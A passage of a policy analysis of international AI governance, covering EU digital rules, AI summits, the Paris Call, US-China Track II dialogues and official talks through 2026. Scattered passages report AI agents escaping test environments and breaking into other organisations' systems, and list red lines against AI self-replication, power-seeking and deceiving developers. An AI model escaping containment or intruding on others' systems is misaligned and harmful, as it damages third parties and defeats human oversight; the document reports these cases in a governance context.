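Vance's complaint about foreign governments mainly concerned the EU. Washington objects especially to the Digital Markets Act, which stops the largest online platforms from favouring their own products, and the Digital Services Act, which makes platforms deal with illegal content and other risks. The European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act in April 2025, and fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in December. Later that month the State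 Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had denounced China's social scoring, from entering the United States.

The charge has some basis. The Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the Commission designates by their size and number of users. By 2024 it had designated seven: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Booking and ByteDance. All except ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, are American or, like Amsterdam-based Booking, have an American parent. While lawmakers were debating the thresholds in 2021, Andreas Schwab, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, told the Financial Times that they should not add a European gatekeeper "just to please Biden".

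Schwab was also defending the principle that the law should start with the companies that had the most market power. Those companies would be mostly American under almost any measure of size. European lawmakers knew whom the law would affect, but an American official who believes that the EU wrote it out of hostility is probably wrong.

The charge is weaker against the AI Act, which applies to any company that sells AI in the EU. In 2023 Mistral ran one of the strongest campaigns to soften its rules for general-purpose models, with support from the French and German governments. American companies also appear to disagree about whether the rules are tolerable. When the Commission published a voluntary code in 2025 to help companies comply, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, but Meta refused.

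The Commission's 2026 inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic will test this argument. That summer, both companies disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. The Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers only since August.

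American officials could easily see the Commission's investigations of two American companies as more unfair treatment. But the incidents are real, and at least one may have harmed Europeans directly, since Reuters reported in September that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, which would be an objection to the inquiries regardless of the Commission's motives. A better test of fairness is whether the Commission asks other developers the same questions. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the other models that acted outside the limits of their tests that year.

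Proof that the European Commission treats all companies alike would remove one American grievance but not the main one. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs over digital taxes and rules that he thought discriminated against American technology. Even if the rules were neutral, American companies would pay most of the fines because they have most of the market, so American and European interests would still conflict.

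### Europe's fear of dependence

Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply about 70 per cent of Europe's cloud computing, the rented servers on which many companies and government offices run their software. This dependence is one source of European mistrust of Washington, as many officials worry that an American government could cut off these services or use them to obtain data.

Two events in 2025 made the worry more concrete. After the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. In June a Microsoft executive told French senators under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's consent.

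Europe's dependence and the American government's legal reach are therefore both facts, but Europeans can't know how likely Washington is to use that reach. Their wish for independence also predates the present quarrel. In 2024, before Trump returned to office, Roberts and colleagues described how the EU was pursuing "digital sovereignty" to rely less on foreign technology. A friendlier American president might make the policy less urgent but wouldn't change the market shares.

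Fear of falling behind has also made European leaders more sympathetic to parts of Vance's argument. At the Paris summit Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, announced a plan to raise €200 billion to invest in AI, and the same week the Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. These decisions had taken months to prepare, so Vance's speech at the summit can't explain them. A report on European competitiveness by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had recommended simpler digital rules the previous September.

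European businesses have also adopted the language of the race. Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (December 2026) reports on an alliance formed to "win the AI race". Most European governments seem to want AI to be safe and also want some of it to be European, and these aims are compatible. But a Chinese or American reader could take the alliance as proof that Europe's concern with safety was only a way to slow its rivals down.

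### China's proposals and the American answer at the UN

China responded to its exclusion from the Western groups partly by proposing its own. In October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley Park, Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that stressed equal rights for developing countries. The action plan that Premier Li Qiang presented in July 2025 called for "global solidarity" and common technical standards. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and Xi repeated the proposal at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn.

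Chinese officials present the organisation as a way to give poorer countries a say in rules that rich ones would otherwise write. The argument appeals to some countries because most of Africa, Asia and Latin America had no representative in the Bletchley testing group. Washington mainly sees an attempt to spread Chinese influence, and its July 2025 AI Action Plan instructs officials to counter that influence in international bodies. Neither view is a misperception, because an organisation in Shanghai could help poorer countries and also give China an advantage, much as the summits have given Britain and France a prominent place in AI diplomacy.

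The EU has reasons to accept part of each view. Like China, it supports UN work on AI, but it also wants international rules to protect people from their own governments. Its preferred treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the EU, Britain and the Biden administration all signed in September 2024. China could join the organisation in Shanghai without changing how it treats its citizens, but it could hardly join the convention without such changes.

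The UN has been the main place where the United States, Europe and China all meet. Roberts and colleagues recount that at the Security Council's first session on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said American export controls were undermining the prospects for cooperation. Even so, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March 2024, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI skills.

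The American position changed under Trump. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. China endorsed multilateral oversight, and had wanted the UN to have a larger role since at least 2023. China Focus calls this a reversal of the two countries' roles, though only the United States had changed its position.

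Kratsios was describing something much stronger than what the UN had created. A month earlier, the General Assembly had set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly discussion among governments, neither of which could give orders to a country or a company. If American officials thought these bodies would control AI, they were mistaken. They may have feared instead that weak bodies would gradually become stronger, a reasonable worry about any institution. In either case, reading the UN resolution more carefully would probably not have changed their minds, because they objected to where these bodies might lead as well as to the bodies themselves.

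### What everyone signed in New Delhi

India held the fourth summit in February 2026 and wanted it to help countries other than the United States and China. Many participants hoped that "middle powers" could find a way to share in the benefits of AI, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Few Chinese participants attended because the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year (*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, 2026).

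On 20 February, before the declaration came out, Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). He urged countries to gain "sovereignty" over AI by building on American technology (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026)). A European official who already worried about depending on Microsoft might have doubted that this would make Europe more sovereign.

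The United States then endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* found this noteworthy because Washington had refused the Paris statement a year before. The declaration's wording explains much of the change. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times, never uses the word "safety", and does not mention market concentration. In it, governments "take note of" optional projects, such as a shared collection of testing tools, and recognise the value of "industry-led voluntary measures".

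The final list of 92 endorsers includes the United States, China, the EU, Britain and every other member of the G7, as well as Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Even countries at war with each other could accept the text because it required nothing of them. The American administration was consistently willing to sign a text that left every decision to national governments and companies, but turned down texts that pointed towards anything more.

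Even governments that sign stronger declarations often do little afterwards. All 193 UNESCO member states supported its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, but by 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO on the tools for carrying it out, according to Roberts and colleagues. A government deciding whether to trust another would learn more from that record than from the signatures.

### The Paris Call

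The escapes of AI agents in the summer of 2026 gave the next declaration a more specific purpose. President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, most of whom joined by video. The signers of the resulting Paris Call committed mainly to building a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, holding developers responsible for safety, and sharing warnings about serious incidents.

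Some of the commitments are fairly concrete. In the version the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations", including during training and internal use, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The promises on testing and sharing warnings are looser. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signers agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing warnings. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk.

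The first signers were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. By the next day, the Dutch list also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Synthesia and Sakana AI, which is missing from the Dutch list. Hugging Face signed the same promises as OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July.

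The official versions also differ by one word. The French and Dutch texts list "verification" among the areas where the participants agreed that results were urgent, but the Canadian text leaves it out. The sentence is not binding, and the difference may be only a drafting error. It is still awkward, because verification is what countries that mistrust each other most need from an agreement.

Neither the EU nor Germany appears on the lists. The EU had less need of the Call, because its AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest models to assess them and report serious incidents. But only three EU members had joined this European initiative, which made it a weak answer to the American charge that Europe would rather regulate than lead.

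China's absence is harder to explain, since Beijing gave no public reason. One possible reason is that signing would have meant endorsing a testing system that other countries had built without China. The text relies on earlier work by the G7 and the network of former safety institutes, and China belongs to neither. If that was the reason, offering China a place in the network would matter more than changing Chinese beliefs about Europe.

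The United States refused the Call although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, so it almost certainly knew what the text said. Ten days later, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good", but that its bad elements needed careful management. He added, "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)). At the same gathering, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

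Trump's own policy was less absolute. His administration already had a pre-release review of new models, which the German Marshall Fund calls only "nominally" voluntary. American officials were therefore willing to check dangerous models, but they wanted to set the terms themselves. Anyone in Brussels who concluded from the speech in Shenzhen that Washington did not care about AI risks would be mistaken. Correcting that misperception might lead to useful exchanges between testers, but probably not to an American signature.

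On 23 November, four days after Trump's speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026). The EU could support both the framework and the oversight with little change to its own law. Washington had just rejected the idea of a global framework. Beijing would probably welcome one, but independent oversight would mean letting outsiders check what Chinese companies and officials do. None of the texts China has signed at these summits requires such checks.

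## Unofficial dialogues and translation as remedies

Researchers and former officials can talk to their foreign counterparts without an agreement between their governments. In 2020, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and their British and Chinese co-authors placed much of their hope in such people. They pointed out that two academics can work together even when each strongly criticises the other's government. They recommended joint research on AI ethics and governance, translation of important documents, conferences that rotate between continents, and exchanges for doctoral students and young researchers.

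### What became of the 2020 recommendations

The paper received little attention outside academia, as Gabbott noted, so people who later did what it recommended probably had other reasons. Some conferences did begin to change locations. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, met in Rwanda in 2023 and Singapore in 2025. The conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, which the paper had criticised for staying in the United States, met in Oxford in 2022 and Madrid in 2025.

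Exchanges between the United States and China shrank. In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that his administration accused of helping the Chinese military, and China closed its borders for almost three years during the pandemic. The number of Americans studying in China fell from more than 11,000 in 2018–19 to fewer than 500 in 2022–23.

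Joint research went better, though on a small scale. CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023) describes a series of workshops that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Yi Zeng held, which built on the paper. China Focus lists a 2025 study of AI safety by Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford research group. In March 2026, Chinese scholars at Fudan University and researchers from the American Safe AI Forum compared their countries' rules for the most advanced models.

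The paper's best argument for translation concerns one phrase in China's 2017 AI plan. In the English version that most Americans read, China is to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Participants in the workshop behind the paper preferred "a primary AI innovation center of the world", which leaves room for others. Chinese has no articles, so a translator has to choose between "a" and "the". Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, went further than either version when he said of China, "By 2030 they will dominate the industries of AI." A softer translation might have kept him from saying this, but it probably would not have removed the worry behind it, which other parts of the plan supported.

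ÓhÉigeartaigh and Yi Zeng also edited the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development*. Its two volumes contain five documents, including the 2020 paper in Chinese and Japanese. Others have translated far more, including the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who publishes a newsletter of Chinese writing on AI, and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which has a large collection of Chinese documents in English. In 2026 the newsletter aisafetychina reported that Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, had urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference. It also quoted China's ambassador in Washington, who wanted both countries to "check brakes before setting off".

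American officials who read only English can learn a good deal about what Chinese policy advisers think. But the race narrative and the myth of a national social credit score persist, even though the 2017 plan and accurate accounts of social credit have been available in English for years.

### Seven years of talks between Brookings and Tsinghua

A Track II dialogue is a series of talks between experts and former officials who do not negotiate for their governments. The best-established one on AI between Americans and Chinese began in October 2019, after people from the Brookings Institution approached Fu Ying, then chair of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), that summer. The two organisations had held 14 rounds by September 2026, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. More than 40 people attended the latest round, in Munich in February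 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026).

Private donors pay for the dialogue. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, leads the American team. Its members have included Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and Chris Meserole, who now heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. CISS draws on a pool of nearly 30 Chinese experts.

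Several dialogue participants explained their methods at the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). In the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail, and Meserole thinks these had the most effect. An American who believes that Chinese officers don't understand AI's flaws will expect them to deploy it too early, and may decide that the United States can't wait for its own safety checks. An accurate Chinese memo weakens that argument by showing that the Chinese side understands the flaws.

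Schneider's war games served a similar purpose. She wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident, without saying whether the weapon was Chinese or American. At some meetings she put people from both countries on the same team. The two sides also took turns choosing scenarios, which showed each side what the other feared most.

The participants also discovered that they differed over AGI. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, had the impression that the Chinese were more sceptical about how soon it would arrive, or whether it would arrive at all. This was useful to know in 2024, when the congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, but nothing in the commission's published report suggests that its members had heard this.

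### How two glossaries define the same words

Early in the dialogue, the participants found that they were using the same terms to mean different things. A working group chose a list of terms, and each team then wrote its own definitions. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, took encouragement from the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five official nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of work. The AI teams published their first lists in August 2024. In February 2025 they exchanged 20 terms about risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

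The result was two glossaries that differ on important points, though China Daily calls it a shared glossary. The American definitions are in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). The Chinese ones below come from Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) and, for loss of control, from its *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

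| Term | American experts | Chinese experts |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if the operator can override it | Either "acceptable" or "unacceptable"; an unacceptable one has five features, including that nobody can stop it once activated |
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, can judge whether an attack is lawful, and use a tested weapon they have trained on | A human confirms at critical points, such as verifying the target and just before the strike |
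| Loss of control | Humans cannot direct or oversee the system | The system departs from its intended objectives, or humans cannot effectively oversee it or intervene |

Suppose both governments signed a ban on autonomous weapons without defining them. An American official would think the ban covered a drone that finds and attacks its own targets, even if it has a recall button. The Chinese glossary follows a 2022 Chinese government paper that would prohibit only weapons it classes as unacceptable. A weapon is unacceptable only if it is lethal, free of human control for the whole mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human prediction, so a drone with a recall button would be legal. If China then deployed thousands of these drones, American officials would accuse it of cheating, while Chinese officials could sincerely believe they had kept their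 word.

But this difference may reflect a conflict of interest rather than a misunderstanding. Few generals want a weapon they can't stop, so the Chinese definition lets Beijing support a ban while giving up almost nothing. In that case, the glossary would reveal a conflict that vague wording had hidden. Knowing this before a negotiation is still useful, although it makes agreement look harder.

The Chinese definition of meaningful human control is sometimes stricter than the American one. A weapon that picks its own targets after an operator carefully decides to launch it could meet the American definition but would fail the Chinese one, which requires confirmation just before the strike.

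The term "loss of control" would cause more trouble in an incident-warning scheme. The Chinese glossary counts terrorists using a model to learn how to build biological or nuclear weapons as a loss of control. American experts would normally call this misuse, because the model is doing what its user asks. If the two governments had promised to report only losses of control and such a case occurred in the United States, Beijing might expect a warning that nobody in Washington thought to send, and might take the silence for concealment.

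Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who worked on the glossary, told the webinar that its purpose was partly "understanding why we define things differently". China Focus calls the glossary more technically precise than anything the US government has produced on AI terms, which is hard to accept because many of the glossary's American definitions, including the one for autonomous weapons, are quoted from Pentagon documents.

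### Scientists' statements from Beijing, Shanghai and Singapore

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together more scientists than security experts. The Safe AI Forum has convened five meetings since October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about whether it can do any of these things. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

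Bengio and Yao also took part in the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, which dealt mainly with AI systems that deceive people. Its statement called for governments to require developers to provide evidence of safety before deploying powerful models, and to agree on red lines that outsiders could verify.

Other groups have taken up the idea of red lines, but governments haven't. In July 2025 Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for developers that uses red lines to mark intolerable risks. That September, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures called on governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Less than a month before that deadline, no such agreement exists, and the Paris Call contains no common limits on risk. In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by two American companies broke into other organisations' computer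 systems, which is close to what the scientists had wanted to rule out.

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is a more modest proposal that came out of a conference the Singapore government hosted in April 2025. Its 88 signatories, from 11 countries, divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. They also looked for research that rivals could share without losing an advantage, much as competing aircraft makers share information about accidents. This could help scientists justify joint projects to cautious universities. But agreeing on which questions to study is easier than agreeing on what companies must do once they have the answers.

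China Focus argues that unofficial cooperation survived the political freeze because private foundations pay for it and no president has to approve it. Climate cooperation, by contrast, depended on leaders and shrank when Washington withdrew its support. The argument explains why unofficial cooperation survived, but a programme that doesn't need government support can also run for years without influencing policy.

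### What Cold War experts achieved

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues base their optimism partly on two 1992 studies of epistemic communities, networks of experts who share an understanding of a problem and how to solve it. Peter Haas described how atmospheric scientists helped bring about international protection of the ozone layer. Emanuel Adler studied the strategists who developed the theory of nuclear arms control.

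Around 1960, these strategists, many of them at RAND, Harvard and MIT, argued that defences against missiles could make nuclear war more likely. A state that felt protected might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to overcome the defences. Several strategists joined or advised the Kennedy administration, and American scientists put the argument to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, international meetings that had begun in 1957. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected limits on missile defences in 1967, but his government signed a treaty restricting them in 1972.

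If the scientists changed Soviet minds, then correcting a belief changed what a government did. But the Soviet Union also had practical reasons to sign. Its own defences worked poorly, and the United States had started to build a system that would have been expensive to match. Adler's experts had also persuaded their own government first, an advantage that the AI dialogues lack.

Scientists sometimes offered evidence as well as arguments. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, place seismometers near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. This was stronger evidence of Soviet intentions than a joint statement, because a government planning to hide its tests would have been much less likely to allow it. The nearest equivalent for AI would be American and Chinese testers examining each other's models. Participants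 in the dialogues have proposed discussing this but haven't arranged it.

Many other dialogues have had no effect on policy. *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), Dalia Dassa Kaye's RAND study of unofficial talks in the Middle East and South Asia, found that participants often came to understand each other better but struggled to spread their ideas at home or influence their governments. Former officials from India and Pakistan have met in the Neemrana dialogue since 1991, but the two countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a limited war the next year.

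A dialogue on cybersecurity is perhaps the closest precedent for AI. The American think tank CSIS and a Chinese institute with ties to China's intelligence service began it in 2009. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. The dialogue may have helped both sides understand what they were promising, but American officials had let it be known a few weeks earlier that they were preparing sanctions, which probably better explains the timing of the agreement.

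### Whether any official text on AI came from a dialogue

Showing that a dialogue shaped policy requires evidence that an idea appeared there before it appeared in government documents, and some sign of who passed it to the government. The organisers' best candidate is Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Kahl said at the webinar that the Brookings-Tsinghua participants had already identified this as an area of agreement.

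But the United States had adopted the same principle for itself in its 2022 nuclear policy review, when Kahl was in charge of policy at the Pentagon. The idea may therefore have come into the dialogue from the government. The talks could still have mattered by showing American officials that China would accept it, though neither government has published anything confirming this.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which an influential standards body issued in September 2025, is another possible case, since it warns that AI could escape human control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats the framework as a guide to the thinking of Chinese technical experts and policy advisers. The Beijing red lines, which came out 18 months before the framework, may have influenced some of these experts and advisers. The Brookings-Tsinghua glossary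 can't be the source of the warning, because the Chinese team finished its definition of loss of control three months after the framework appeared, and that definition quotes the framework.

The most promising case is a more recent one, from September 2026, when the Chinese foreign ministry announced that China and the United States would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Before President Trump's visit to Beijing that May, Xiao Qian had called for stronger communication about major AI incidents in an essay reprinted in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Xiao's centre also does research for the ministry. But Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, so officials could easily have thought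 of the idea themselves.

The dialogue seems to have been less useful for preparing official meetings. China-US Focus credits unofficial talks with laying "an important foundation" for such meetings. But in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Hass called the Biden administration's one official AI dialogue with China "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda. By then, experts from both countries had been discussing each other's expectations for more than four years.

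The dialogues may have had influence even though there is no clear evidence of it. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, says that governments have "total deniability" about what comes out of it. An official who borrowed an idea from the talks would have little reason to say so.

Other dialogues try to reach governments more directly. A Track II group on the digital economy wrote a joint text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Officials attend a semi-official "Track 1.5" dialogue, which had AI on its agenda when it met in Beijing in August 2026, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Tsinghua CISS also runs a dialogue with Europeans, and the scenarios it uses include an AI system that mistakes a civilian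 ship for a military one. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) recommends inviting people from defence and foreign ministries to observe future rounds.

### Objections and the organisers' replies

People who join a dialogue on AI risk probably already think that the risks are serious and that talking helps. Xiao reports that experts on both sides share similar concerns, but this may reflect who attends more than what either country thinks. Hass replies that the participants aren't looking for the lowest common denominator, and the glossaries support him because they record real disagreements. Still, the people most convinced that the other country wants dominance are unlikely to attend. Xiao believes the dialogue has built trust among its members, but says that trust between the two countries declined over the same years.

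Another objection is that Chinese institutes are too close to the state. CISS does projects for three ministries, including the foreign ministry. The same doubt applies to China's AI safety association, launched by researchers from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and BAAI. The Carnegie Endowment describes it as a loose coalition, not an independent institute.

A Chinese expert with no access to officials could speak more freely but would be much less useful for finding out what Beijing thinks or for carrying a message back. The American team also includes former senior officials, but they can attack their government's policy in public, which their Chinese counterparts can seldom do. It is probably sensible to treat what CISS scholars say about Chinese policy as well informed, but to be cautious about their praise for it.

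Either side could use the talks to gather information or to buy time. Gathering information is partly the purpose. China Focus urges Washington to regard the dialogues as "intelligence, not concession", and a war game that shows what the other side fears is useful to both. Sharing technical detail about weapons or models would be dangerous, but the published glossaries and summaries contain none. There is also little sign that the talks have delayed action. The United States introduced its broad chip controls three years into the Brookings-Tsinghua talks and tightened them twice more by the end of 2024. The dialogue evidently didn't prevent new sanctions, though Xiao told the webinar that they made it harder.

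Participants answer the argument from mistrust by saying that the talks don't depend on trust. Edelman says they rest on "mutual interest", because neither government wants terrorists to get biological weapons or a faulty system to start a war. Xiao's equally modest proposals in *Beyond the AI Race* are exchanges on safety testing, parallel exercises, and ways to communicate when nobody knows who or what caused an incident.

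Participants can also face criticism at home, as Bernie Sanders did from conservatives over his 2026 panel with two Chinese scientists. Transformer reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in a post that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". The week after the panel, the Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official AI talks, with Bessent leading the American side. A young analyst hoping for a government job has less protection than a treasury secretary when talking to Chinese counterparts.

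The Brookings and Tsinghua teams dealt with this risk by publishing nothing for the first few years. Meserole says the privacy took pressure off the conversations and helped to build trust. But it also meant the early memos could correct the beliefs only of the participants and anyone they briefed.

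## Official talks between Washington and Beijing, 2024 to 2026

Before September 2026, the American and Chinese governments had held only one official meeting devoted to AI, while the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had held 14 rounds of their unofficial dialogue. Officials can promise things that scholars can't, such as a warning when an AI system goes wrong. But each government publishes its own account of what it promised, and the accounts don't always match.

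### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who had worked on the chip controls, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a team that also included science, industry and internet officials.

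The Americans wanted to compare how each government handled the technical risks, and had said beforehand that their technology controls were not up for negotiation. The Chinese wanted to discuss those controls and a leading role for the United Nations. Afterwards Washington said it had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", while Beijing said it had objected to American "restrictions and suppression". Better preparation could have given the two teams a common agenda, but it would not have removed either complaint.

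Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima that November. Both governments reported, in almost the same words, that the leaders had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders also called for care in developing military AI.

The nuclear statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It still allows an AI system to judge whether a radar signal is an incoming missile and to advise a president who has a few minutes to respond. Neither government can check whether the other is keeping the promise, but both will probably keep it, since few leaders would want to give that decision to a machine. The statement therefore changed little in practice, but each government learned from it that the other had considered the problem and reached the same conclusion.

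### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

The Geneva meeting ended without a date for another, and Biden left office eight months later. The next official AI dialogue came 28 months after Geneva. In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* noted that it would be the first under President Trump.

Trump and Xi had revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. According to Xiao and colleagues, the two leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, although Lim and Kok write that the two sides did not formalise it at the time. The summit's other outcomes were similarly vague. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington advertised deals and Beijing a doctrine. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures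 Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes the new relationship as based on "fairness and reciprocity". Beijing's description in September put "respect" first, a word that Chinese officials often use to mean staying out of matters such as Taiwan.

Over the summer, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI, Asia Times reported. Former American officials, meanwhile, expected the talks to give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The Chinese explanation is doubtful, because the best American models were still ahead, and Washington had reason enough to talk after American AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. If it was a misperception, it did no obvious harm, because China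 came to the talks anyway.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters that he had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The two sides left chip controls out of the talks, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The Chinese report, which China Daily reprinted as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), contained one sentence on AI and did not mention the proposal.

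Four days later a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Talks on AI had thus moved from security officials and diplomats to trade negotiators, who meet often (this was their eighth round) and have their leaders' attention. The drawback is that either side could start withholding warnings about AI in a trade dispute.

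Days before the New York talks, CNN reported the kind of error that such warnings might be for. An American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, and the resulting report said the ship was carrying nuclear material. According to CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television programme, American forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer rechecked the report and found the mistake. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese technology site, adds that the ship was Chinese and that the false report said it was heading for Iran.

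If CNN's account is right, this is an unusually clear case of misperception, because the belief was false and correcting it changed what the military did. But the correction came from inside the American command, and a Chinese denial over a hotline might not have persuaded anyone. The Huxiu commentator infers from the dates that the near miss led to the incident channel. The near miss may have made the channel more urgent, but the two governments had already been planning AI talks for months.

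Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but each government soon published its own list of results (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both governments announced an AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese list also included a planned memorandum between the two militaries on preventing crises and communicating during them.

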